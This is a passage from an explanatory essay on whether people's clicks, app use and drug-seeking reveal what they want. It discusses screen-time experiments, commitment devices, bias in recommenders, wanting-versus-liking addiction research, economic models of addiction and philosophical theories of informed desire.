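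Setting limits on one's own app use indicates temptation, because a person who expected to follow their plans would have no reason to restrict themselves. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used the six apps 22 minutes (16%) less per day. In the final weeks, more than three-quarters of them still had limits strict enough to constrain their use.

Participants partly foresaw their own behaviour. They predicted almost exactly how much the bonus would reduce their use, and they expected the reduction to outlast the payments. Yet they barely cut down beforehand, although a weaker habit would have made the bonus easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues estimate that participants responded only 12% as strongly as they would have if they had fully taken their habits into account. The control group also underestimated its future use by about 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded people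 of their recent use of the apps.

### What the 31% estimate assumes

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps. In their model, the 22-minute reduction grows because using an app less today weakens the habit, which reduces use tomorrow and weakens the habit further. The reduction eventually reaches 48 minutes, 31% of the original 153.

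The experiment measured the 22 minutes directly, but the 48-minute estimate depends on a model in which demand changes linearly with price, the habit stock fades by a constant proportion, and limits remove all temptation. The last assumption probably makes the estimate too low, because many people extended their time. On the other hand, the surveys guided people in setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers suspect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

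The participants had answered an advert on Facebook or Instagram, and they were younger, better educated and more often female than the US population. Adjusting for these differences made the estimate larger. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more because of it. The model also leaves out the effect of one person's use on their friends. If people post less, their friends have less reason to look, so the effect across a whole network could be larger.

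The limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes but increased use of other phone apps by 12 minutes. The researchers detected no increase in the use of other apps with the bonus, and could not explain the difference.

The most important assumption is that people's plans were right. The 31% is time beyond what they would have chosen in advance, so if the plans were unrealistic, some of that time may not have been a mistake. The surveys give the plans some support. Both treatments lowered scores on a questionnaire about addictive phone use, and people less often reported losing sleep or using the phone mindlessly. Those with limits also became more positive about their phone's effect on their lives. But the gains in general well-being were small, and for the limits they could easily have been due to chance.

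The figure doesn't mean that 31% of users have a problem, since 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. It also doesn't identify which minutes a person would rather not have spent, so a recommender that reduced the value of every minute by 31% would still rank its recommendations in the same order.

Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a 2026 summary of a policy brief by the same economists, gives the share as about one-third of social media use. It draws on the 2020 experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. Whether heavy use of this kind is a clinical addiction is a separate question.

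### Paying to restrict oneself

A commitment device is a way for people to restrict or penalise their own future choices, such as a screen-time limit that they can't immediately override. Economists value these devices as evidence because the person gives something up. On average, participants in the phone experiment were willing to forgo $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

In other experiments that Laibson's 2010 slides summarise, the share of people who accepted a commitment varied widely:

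| Commitment | Share who accepted |
|---|---|
| Proofreaders set themselves early deadlines, with a $1 penalty for each day late | 37 of 51 |
| Workers chose a contract that halved their piece rate if they missed a target | 39% |
| Bank customers in the Philippines opened a savings account that restricted withdrawals | 28% |
| Smokers deposited money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test | 11% |

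The workers who chose the contract could never earn more under it than under the ordinary one, and could earn much less. They probably chose it because they expected that, without it, they would work less than they wanted to.

But some people may accept a commitment because they misunderstand it or want to please the experimenter. Carrera and colleagues found such effects in a study of commitment contracts. Allcott and colleagues think their own result is less vulnerable to them, because people kept setting limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting an unfamiliar contract once. People who used the limits more also tended to score higher on other measures of self-control problems.

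Refusing a commitment proves even less. Laibson (2018) distinguishes naifs, who believe they will quit smoking next week despite having failed for years, from sophisticates, who know they will give in next week too. Naifs see no need for a commitment device, while sophisticates may want to keep their options open in case something changes. Ericson and Laibson point out more generally that people can put extra weight on the present without wanting to commit themselves. So if someone has never set a screen-time limit, a platform can't conclude that they are happy with how they spend their time.

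Even a person who wants a commitment may choose the wrong one. The proofreaders who set their own deadlines earned $13 on average, compared with $5 for those with a single deadline at the end and $20 for those given evenly spaced deadlines by the experimenters. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, observes that doctoral programmes likewise impose a series of deadlines on their students.

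A commitment also shows only what a person wanted when they were planning. If people had kept strictly to their phone limits, they would have cut their usual daily use across all apps by about 53 minutes. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people extended their time when they reached a limit. A designer could treat either the limit or the extensions as evidence of what the person wants. The limit is probably the better guide to what they would endorse, because they set it with the whole day in view, but someone who extends it every evening for a month may have set it too low.

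### Learning from automatic behaviour

Commitment devices provide some evidence of whether people want to spend an hour on an app, but not of whether they want to make a half-second tap. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied what algorithms learn from such quick behaviour. They looked at prejudice because people may favour their own group in a snap decision even if they wouldn't on reflection.

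Their model assumes that a person clicks on a post with a probability that depends on its value to them, u, and on a bias, b, against people outside their group:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − b)))

Suppose a post has a value of 1, and b for posts from another group is 0.1 when the person chooses carefully and 0.5 when they scroll quickly. If the post comes from their own group, for which b is zero, they click on it 73% of the time. If it comes from another group, they click on it 71% of the time when choosing carefully and 62% of the time when scrolling quickly. An algorithm that treats clicks as preferences would assign the other group's post a lower value, even though the person values both equally.

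To test the idea, the researchers asked people to choose films that strangers had recommended. They assigned the strangers' names at random, so that each recommendation seemed to come from either the participant's own group or another one. They also rushed some participants. People favoured recommendations from their own group, and did so more when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was also more biased than one trained on the unrushed choices.

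This design avoids the usual problem with inferring impulse from response times, because the experimenters decided who had to hurry.

The researchers then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and people mostly scroll through these without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, which people consider more carefully. Participants in the United States said how much they wanted to see each item, and the researchers compared these answers with Facebook's rankings.

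News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even when participants had said they wanted to see them just as much. Posts from a participant's own group in the bottom quarter for interest ranked almost as high as other-group posts in the second quarter. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know. Both results held in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

The Facebook evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence, because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people behave when using them. Participants may also have overstated their interest in posts by people outside their own group to look unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that such overstatement should have produced an apparent bias in the friend suggestions too.

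An algorithm can also turn a slight bias into a consistent one. Suppose people click on 51% of posts from their own group and 50% of otherwise similar posts from another. The difference would be hard to see in one person's clicks. But if a system ranks posts by predicted click rate, it puts every post from the person's own group above every similar post from the other group. People see the top posts first and click on them more, which adds to the bias in the next round of data.

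Designers can reduce this problem without identifying which clicks were automatic by giving more weight to data from settings where people tend to choose carefully. Facebook, for example, could rely more on which friends someone chose to add, and less on how they scroll, to learn whose posts they want to see. However, people add friends much less often than they scroll, and they may no longer want to hear from a friend they added ten years ago.

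## Compulsion and addiction: wanting without liking

A man who has lost too much money betting on football decides to stop. If he puts £10 on the cup final anyway, he has acted on an impulse. If he still opens the betting app at half-time without thinking, and closes it as soon as he notices, that is a habit. If he has deleted the app five times, reinstalled it within days each time, and last month bet his rent money, that is a compulsion, which is behaviour that continues although the person tries to stop or sees that it harms them.

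Addiction is a lasting condition in which cues trigger strong wanting and the behaviour continues despite serious harm. A gambler may still have to fight an urge when he sees an advert showing the odds a year after his last bet. Sustaining an addiction also takes more ingenuity than following a habit. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that people addicted to drugs keep having to find new ways to raise money and new people to buy from, which nobody could do automatically.

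The man who stayed up for the thriller presumably enjoyed it. But research on addiction suggests that people can come to want something more and more without enjoying it more, and in extreme cases perhaps without enjoying it at all. Their pauses and taps would then come from real wanting, as the second premise requires, but would be a poor guide even to what they enjoy.

### What dopamine does

For much of the twentieth century, researchers thought people took drugs at first for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal. This didn't explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, or why they become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory in 1993 to explain these cases.

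The theory separates wanting, the motivational drive towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure it gives. Many scientists believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure. Berridge had tested this by watching rats' faces, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as much as ever when an experimenter put sweet fluid in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no more signs of enjoying it.

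Studies of people have found similar evidence. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do.

Dopamine neurons often respond more to a cue that a reward is coming than to the reward itself, and according to the theory, the cue becomes attractive in its own right. If a lever appears just before food, some rats approach and nibble the lever. How attractive a cue becomes also depends on the state of the body, an idea that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates. The smell of bread, for example, attracts a hungry person more than a full one.

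In vulnerable people, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to the drug and its cues, a change called sensitisation. It can last for years after the person stops. Sensitisation amplifies wanting but not liking, so the gap between the two grows. The extra wanting comes in bursts, mostly when the person meets a cue in a place where they expect to be able to use the drug. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, but it rises as landing approaches.

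The theory doesn't require that people stop enjoying the drug. In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol problems reported wanting alcohol more over the years, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and other prominent researchers reject parts of it. Some argue that addiction blunts the dopamine system, and that addicted people use drugs mainly to relieve distress. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy use may cause the blunting rather than result from it, and that brain scans tend to miss sensitisation because people don't expect drugs in a scanner. There is strong evidence that dopamine drives wanting more than pleasure, but it is less certain that sensitisation is the main reason people become addicted.

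### A lever that meant disgusting salt

If wanting came only from remembered pleasure, nobody could want something that had always been unpleasant. Berridge tested this with a different Robinson, his colleague Mike Robinson, in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They gave 12 rats a solution about three times as salty as seawater. Rats usually refuse to drink it, so they pumped it into the rats' mouths through a tube. A metal lever slid out of the wall just before each dose. A second lever preceded sugar, and a third preceded nothing.

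The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them with drugs that produce the signals of severe salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Once their salt levels had recovered, most of the attraction disappeared.

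The researchers explain this with a formula. If we leave out any later rewards, the pull of a cue is

V = r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned and κ depends on its present state. Normally κ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and V equals the learned value. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −2 and salt deficiency raises κ to 20. Using natural logarithms, V becomes −2 + 3, or 1, and the lever now attracts the rat. If κ multiplied the learned value instead, the deficiency would have made the lever more repulsive. The formula does need a κ that applies only to salt, since the sugar lever became no more attractive.

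The experiment shows that wanting can appear without any memory of pleasure, but not that it can appear without pleasure at the time. The rats liked the salt when they tasted it later that day, and most were licking their lips at the lever before they had tasted any.

### Rats that returned to an electric shock

In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) tested rats with an object that remained unpleasant, a metal rod that gave painful shocks. They altered neurons in the central amygdala, a brain area that helps to give things motivational importance, so that laser light from an implanted fibre would activate them. They then put each rat in a chamber with the rod. The laser switched on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

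In control rats, the laser had no effect on the neurons. These rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could, and many kicked bedding over it. The stimulated rats touched it about five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at every shock, as the controls did, but returned within seconds or minutes, and most chewed the rod. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it repeatedly. Rats also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

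Even if the laser felt good, that can't be the whole reason the rats put up with the shocks. The laser did not attract rats to a wooden block, or to a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, tested this more directly by letting rats switch on the laser for its own sake. About 60% did so, but both these rats and the rest kept going back to the shock rod. In the two groups of stimulated rats, those that worked for the laser touched the rod about 17 times a day, and those that didn't touched it about 14 times. Only 11 rats were in the second category, so the laser's own appeal may have added something.

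When Nguyen and Berridge switched the laser off, the rats touched the rod less than a quarter as often as before, and contacts rose again when the laser came back on. So the rats had not simply come to value the rod. These experiments show that a brain can produce wanting for something that only hurts, but they don't show how often this happens without a laser. Robinson and Berridge suggest it may occur only in a few extreme human addictions.

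### Working for a drug without feeling it

The closest human parallel is a small experiment by Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991), *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*. Five volunteers who had used heroin could press a lever to get injections. Most of them worked for a dose of morphine so low that they said it had no effect and must be a placebo, but they did not work for a real placebo.

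Robinson and Berridge describe a similar result with cocaine. Users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as wanting without conscious pleasure. The doses may have given some faint pleasure that the volunteers could not put into words, and five people is a very small sample. Still, the results complicate any simple rule about whether to trust behaviour or statements. The button presses were a better guide than the volunteers' statements to what they would do next, but did not show whether the injections did them any good.

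Larger-scale evidence comes from a side effect of Parkinson's drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or internet use. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have such problems. Some patients also crave far more of a dopamine medicine than their doctors prescribe, without liking it more than other patients do.

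### Do people look at what they crave?

The incentive-sensitisation theory predicts that drug cues will attract the eyes of addicted people, much as colours previously paired with rewards attracted people's eyes in laboratory experiments. If gaze followed craving closely, an eye tracker could detect an urge that the person would rather not have.

The link between attention to drug cues and craving is real but weak. Field, Munafò and Franken (2009), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Attentional Bias and Subjective Craving*, combined 68 data sets and found a correlation of 0.19 between the two. The correlation was higher in studies that measured attention directly, for example by tracking eye movements. A later update with the same title covered 110 studies and found a correlation of 0.15. Correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results reduced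 it to between 0.08 and 0.14.

To see how little this is, suppose a system compares two drinkers and guesses that the one who looks longer at a picture of beer has the stronger craving. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the guess is right is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. For 0.15 this gives 55%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

Poor measurement could make the link look weaker than it is. Fuchs-Leitner, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2026), in *Attentional bias for alcohol-related cues in a clinical setting*, tested the consistency of gaze measures in 47 hospital patients who had recently been through alcohol detoxification. The patients saw pairs of pictures, one of an alcoholic drink and one of a soft drink, for two seconds per pair. The researchers calculated how much longer each patient looked at the alcohol, then compared the results from two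 halves of the experiment. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, total looking time scored 0.77. The length of the first fixation scored only 0.32, and the time at which it landed was not reliable at all.

Random error shrinks a correlation by a factor of √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other). Total looking time had a reliability of 0.77 and the craving questionnaire 0.93, so the factor is about 0.85, and a true correlation of 0.18 would appear as 0.15. Measurement error therefore explains little of why total looking time correlates weakly with craving. It matters much more for first fixations, which is a problem because they are the looks people control least.

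In this group, patients with stronger cravings looked longer at alcohol, with a correlation of 0.36 on one craving scale and 0.15 on another, though the second could easily be due to chance. The severity of a patient's alcohol problem made no detectable difference. As a group, the patients looked no longer at alcohol (0.67 seconds) than at soft drinks (0.70 seconds).

Their button presses suggest one reason. After each pair of pictures, a dot appeared on one side and the patient pressed a key to show where it was. Patients responded faster to dots on the alcohol's side when the pictures had been shown for 0.2 seconds, but more slowly when they had been shown for two seconds. This fits a quick pull towards the alcohol followed by an effort to look away, though the study had no comparison group of people without alcohol problems. *Multimodal Psychophysiological Assessment of Craving in Patients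 With Alcohol Dependence* cites earlier studies in which patients who had little craving and were determined to abstain tended to avoid looking at alcohol. A shopping app that treated such patients' short looks as a lack of interest and stopped showing them beer would be doing what they wanted, even if that inference was wrong.

Results also differ between groups of users. In *Attentional Bias, Pupillometry, and Spontaneous Blink Rate*, a virtual-reality experiment with nicotine products, the correlation between gaze and later craving was 0.57 for people who didn't use nicotine every day and 0.10 for daily users. An earlier, smaller experiment, *Using Virtual Reality to Induce and Assess Objective Correlates of Nicotine Craving*, found no clear link. *Failed Attempts to Improve the Reliability of the Alcohol Visual Probe Task* also found no clear link, and the drinkers in it looked at pictures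 of alcohol for as long as they looked at other pictures.

So a long look at a drug cue is slight evidence of an urge. It is even weaker evidence of pleasure, because these studies compared gaze with craving, not with enjoyment of the drug. A patient who craves a drink during treatment has usually come to hospital because they want to stop.

### Rational addicts and cue-triggered mistakes

Economists have disagreed about whether addiction is a mistake. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) modelled addicts as people who look ahead and do what is best for them, given their tastes. It assumed that past use makes the next dose worth more to them, as in the model Allcott and colleagues applied to phones, but also makes them worse off overall.

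Suppose a woman's well-being is 10 on an ordinary day before she has ever smoked. After years of smoking, it is 8 on a day with cigarettes and 4 on a day without. She smokes because 8 is better than 4. She could quit and slowly return towards 10, but only after some bad weeks. She may even have started smoking knowing this would happen, if her well-being was 14 a day in the first months and she cared little about the distant future. On this account she may be unhappy, but taking her cigarettes away would make her unhappier still.

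If smokers plan like this, they should cut down as soon as they learn that prices will rise, because smoking now makes them want more cigarettes later, when cigarettes will cost more. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found this pattern in American cigarette sales, but the test turned out to be weak. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same kind of analysis to other products and found that people appeared to be rationally addicted to milk.

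Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, had better evidence, from tax increases that American states had passed but not yet brought in. Smokers cut down before the increases took effect. But Gruber and Köszegi also showed that smokers with present bias would do the same, so the result supports the idea that smokers look ahead but doesn't show that they follow the plans they would have made in advance.

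In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2004) use dopamine research in an economic model of addiction. In a "cold" mode, the addict weighs costs and benefits, including the risk of future lapses. A cue can trigger a "hot" mode, in which they use the drug whether or not it is worth it to them. Past use makes the hot mode more likely, and avoiding cues makes it less likely. Addicts in this model know about their weakness and try to manage it.

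Suppose the man who has given up betting has a 10% chance of entering the hot mode each evening he watches televised football with adverts for odds. Over 30 evenings, the chance that he bets at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96%. He would bet about three times a month, and a betting app would record him as a regular customer. If he watches recordings without the adverts, and the chance falls to 1% an evening, his chance of betting at least once in the month falls to 26%. Bernheim and Rangel would count his bets as mistakes and infer his preferences from his cold-mode choices, such as switching to recordings.

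Both models predict that people would respond to an announced tax, since a person in the cold mode also looks ahead. They differ over whether an addict could gain from losing an option. Becker and Murphy's addict would never pay to restrict their own future choices, yet some smokers put money into savings accounts that they forfeit if they fail a nicotine test. Gruber and Mullainathan (2005), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, found that people likely to smoke reported being happier when cigarette taxes were higher. That is hard to explain if a tax only makes a good choice more expensive. For direct evidence of the role of cues, Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit rise in measures of cues and craving more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse.

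This evidence favours Bernheim and Rangel, at least for people who are trying to stop. But their hot mode is too simple, because it doesn't allow for someone who feels a strong craving and resists it.

### How much control remains

Some researchers think even talk of a hot mode goes too far. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman drew on large American surveys in which most people who had ever been addicted to an illegal drug had stopped by about age 30, usually without treatment. He also discussed American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Only about one in 20 became addicted again in their first year home, where the drug was harder to get and they had other things to do.

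The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues in *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012) that addicts use drugs for reasons, such as relief from misery, and can hold back when they have good enough reason. She thinks many keep using because they have few better ways to cope. Being able to stop is also different from wanting to, since some addicts are content with their addiction and others hate it.

The best experimental evidence for control over drug use comes from contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for staying off a drug. In a trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994), 40 people dependent on cocaine received counselling, and half of them also earned shopping vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. The vouchers became more valuable with each consecutive clean sample. The voucher group averaged 11.7 weeks of continuous abstinence during the 24-week treatment, and the other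 group averaged 6.0. People who had no control over their use could not have responded to vouchers.

Robinson and Berridge accept most of this. They agree that addiction is nothing like Aristotle's example of compulsion, in which a wind carries a man off. They compare it to starvation, in which food takes over a person's thoughts and becomes very hard to refuse. A starving person might turn down one meal, or several, for a large enough reward and still be under a pressure that most people never face. An addicted person may have to resist an urge hundreds of times, and one failure can be enough for a relapse.

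They also suggest that many people who quit unaided never became strongly sensitised. This could be true, but it risks making the theory impossible to refute unless researchers can measure sensitisation before they know who has quit. The surveys are limited too, because they tend to miss people who have died or are in prison, and because stopping at 30 doesn't show how much control someone had on a particular evening at 25.

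Similar people addicted to the same drug abstained for about twice as long when abstaining earned them vouchers. Continued use therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on how strongly people want the drug, and anyone inferring wants from a record of use alone can't separate the two.

### Is heavy app use an addiction?

The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual and its American counterpart both recognise gambling disorder, and the WHO's also recognises gaming disorder. Neither recognises addiction to social networks, as *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* notes. Researchers who study it mostly rely on questionnaires. *Prevalence and factors associated with social media addiction among undergraduate students* describes the most widely used one, whose six questions cover preoccupation, using the apps to change one's mood, needing more over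 time, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

Many people who call themselves addicted report few of these symptoms. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram at least once a month. Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll* describes the sample as representative. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted to Instagram, but only about 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. Science Media Centre Spain's summary of the study, *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), describes excessive use as a habit in most cases.

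The label "addiction" may do some harm. Anderson and Wood also had some users think of their Instagram use as an addiction. According to Nature Asia (2025), these users blamed both themselves and the platform more for their overuse.

Other studies find much higher rates of addiction. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 35,520 participants that put the rate among university students at 18.4%. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* gives a rate of about 24% for social media users generally. *Effect of attentional bias modification on social media addiction* argues that the symptoms resemble those of gambling and drug addiction.

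Students may well have more trouble than adults in general, but much of the disagreement comes from where researchers set the threshold. Cecilia Cheng and colleagues (2021) combined studies from 32 countries and found a rate of about 5% when a person had to show every symptom, and about 25% under the loosest rules. An estimate of 2% for adults is close to the strict figure. Questionnaire results can also be too high or too low, because people who have read a lot about addictive apps may exaggerate their symptoms and people with a serious problem may deny them.

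Brain research hasn't settled the question yet. Robinson and Berridge now think that sensitisation can develop without drugs, and they cite scans in which gambling cues produce unusually strong brain responses in compulsive gamblers. They report similar findings for binge eating and pornography, but none for social media feeds. They also note that rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food only half the time than to one that always does. A feed where only some posts are good is also unpredictable, but it isn't known whether it affects people the same way.

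The evidence so far suggests that a small minority of users have something like an addiction, and many more have the milder self-control problems that the phone-limit experiment measured. A platform can't identify the minority by how much time they spend on it. *When time slows down* points out that two people can spend the same amount of time on social networks even though only one has a problem.

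A small minority of users can have a large effect on what a system learns. If 2% of users were addicted and each spent five times as long on the app as everyone else, they would account for about 9% of all viewing time. A model that weighted every minute equally would give them more than four times as much weight as their share of users.

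## What it means to endorse a want on reflection

A shop or platform may have identical records for an addict who is content and one who is desperate to stop. A system that discounted everything addicted people do would override those who stand by their behaviour. The third premise of the argument about the crash clip, that the person would endorse the want on reflection, should distinguish these two cases. But philosophers have meant several things by endorsing a want, and their tests sometimes give different results.

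### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) began with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as smoking a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes.

Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He contrasted this with the case of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug, to understand patients better, but does not want to take it.

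Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels that something other than himself has made him do it. The willing addict is just as dependent but is glad of it, and if his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it. Frankfurt also described a "wanton" addict, who has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. All three may take the drug equally often.

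As viewers, most people are probably closer to the wanton than to either of the others. Few have formed a view about whether they want crash clips to appeal to them. If endorsement required an existing second-order desire, most viewing would fail the test, even of videos that people would happily defend if asked. The third premise therefore has to concern what a person would endorse, whether or not they have thought about it.

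It also isn't obvious why second-order desires should be decisive. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that they are simply more desires. A smoker might wish she didn't want cigarettes only because her brother-in-law sneers at her. We could ask whether she wants to have that wish, but we could then ask the same about her answer, and so on without end. Frankfurt thought a person could stop the series by committing themselves decisively to one desire. But people can do this while badly misinformed, so a test of endorsement needs conditions on how the person reached their view.

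### Advice from a better-informed self

Many philosophers have tried to supply these conditions by asking what people would want if they knew more. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) builds up the view in stages. The simplest version, that whatever I desire is good for me, fails when I want a drug without knowing what it will do to me in ten years. So we add that I must know the facts about the drug. I may also need to know what else I could have, be able to understand all this, know from experience what each option is like, and make no mistakes about how to get what I want.

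Richard Brandt proposed a version of this in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). People would repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and see which of their desires survived. David Lewis combined this approach with second-order desires in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), arguing that something is valuable if we would want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as we could.

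These conditions create a new problem, because a person who met them might have different interests. Shemmer imagines a labourer with little education whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard problem is weak evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well. Peter Railton's solution, in *Facts and Values* (1986), was to treat the informed self as an adviser. On this view, the labourer's good is what the adviser would want the labourer to want, given the labourer's actual situation. An adviser with a trained palate might drink expensive wine himself but not recommend it to someone who couldn't taste the difference.

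Most of the conditions are ones that a friend, or a careful survey, could check separately:

| The person… | A want that might fail | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| knows the facts about the thing | Wanting a drug without knowing its long-term effects | Explain the effects and ask again |
| knows the alternatives | Watching crash clips because the feed offers little else | Offer something else |
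| understands the facts | Choosing a loan by its monthly payment | Ask what the loan will cost in total |
| knows what the thing is like | Refusing pineapple without having tasted it | Offer a piece |
| makes no error about means and ends | Starting a two-hour film at ten while planning to be asleep by eleven | Point out the conflict |
| is calm | Ordering next week's snacks while hungry | Ask again after lunch |

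Calm is not part of Railton's definition, but some versions include it, and the Amsterdam snack orders are a good reason to do so.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies any of these corrections. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, Enoch argued, if wanting something makes it good for a person, there is no reason to prefer their informed wants to their actual ones. Someone who insists on the correction seems to assume that some things are good for people regardless of what they want.

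Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of finding out which ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester would vary the order of the flavours and have the person clean their palate between them, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The tester doesn't need an opinion about which flavour ought to win. The precautions ensure that the person reacts to the ice cream as it really is.

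This reply works well for information but less well for calm, because grief or anger can sometimes make a person see what is at stake more accurately. A designer who asks people only when they are calm therefore also assumes that people judge better in that state. That is reasonable for hunger and craving, which distort how people imagine next week, but doubtful for someone who stays up reading news about a war because it upsets them.

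### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The adviser may be impossible, because knowing what a life would be like requires experiencing it as the person living it would, and some experiences exclude others. Norlin (1995), in a review of Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Comparing liquorice ice cream with peach is easy, because eating one doesn't change the person who tastes the other. But anyone who fully appreciates the sympathetic life has feelings that the obtuse life lacks. An adviser who could switch between the two lives might no longer have a personality of their own on which to base a preference.

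Sobel (1994) reached a similar conclusion in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. One arrangement he considered was for the adviser to live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, so that no life affected the experience of the one after it. But the adviser would have to remember all of them at the end to compare them, and it is unclear whether anyone could do so or whether their verdict would be worth having. Sobel's two papers are compatible, since information can improve a want even if nobody could have all of it.

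Rosati also argued that a person might not care what the adviser thinks. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate. An imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them might want them to order chocolate pie, but that gives them no reason to order it. Shemmer describes an adviser who has converted to a religion, which the facts allowed but didn't require, and who now wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer suggests that such advice should count only if the person could in principle accept it, meaning that someone they have good reason to trust could see the justification for it.

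Shemmer points out another difficulty. An informed self may be unkind, so the adviser must also wish the person well. But wishing someone well means wanting what is good for them, which is what the theory was supposed to define. This circularity is a serious problem for a definition of well-being, but a smaller one for a designer, who only needs evidence about what people would stand by and can ask the actual person.

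Most of these objections lose their force if the person doesn't have to know everything. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to views that require a person to know only as much as they can. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise distinguishes between informed preferences, which people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited ability. He defends only informed preferences, and allows the amount of information required to vary with the choice. Deciding whether to see more crash clips requires knowing roughly what they contain, how much time they take and how one tends to feel afterwards, all of which a person can learn without living a second life.

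### Whether a consistent chooser lies underneath

Even this weaker standard seems to assume that removing a person's mistakes leaves a definite preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise behavioural economists for this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They say these economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which gives the agent bad information and carries out its decisions badly. These economists then try to work out what the agent would have chosen without the shell.

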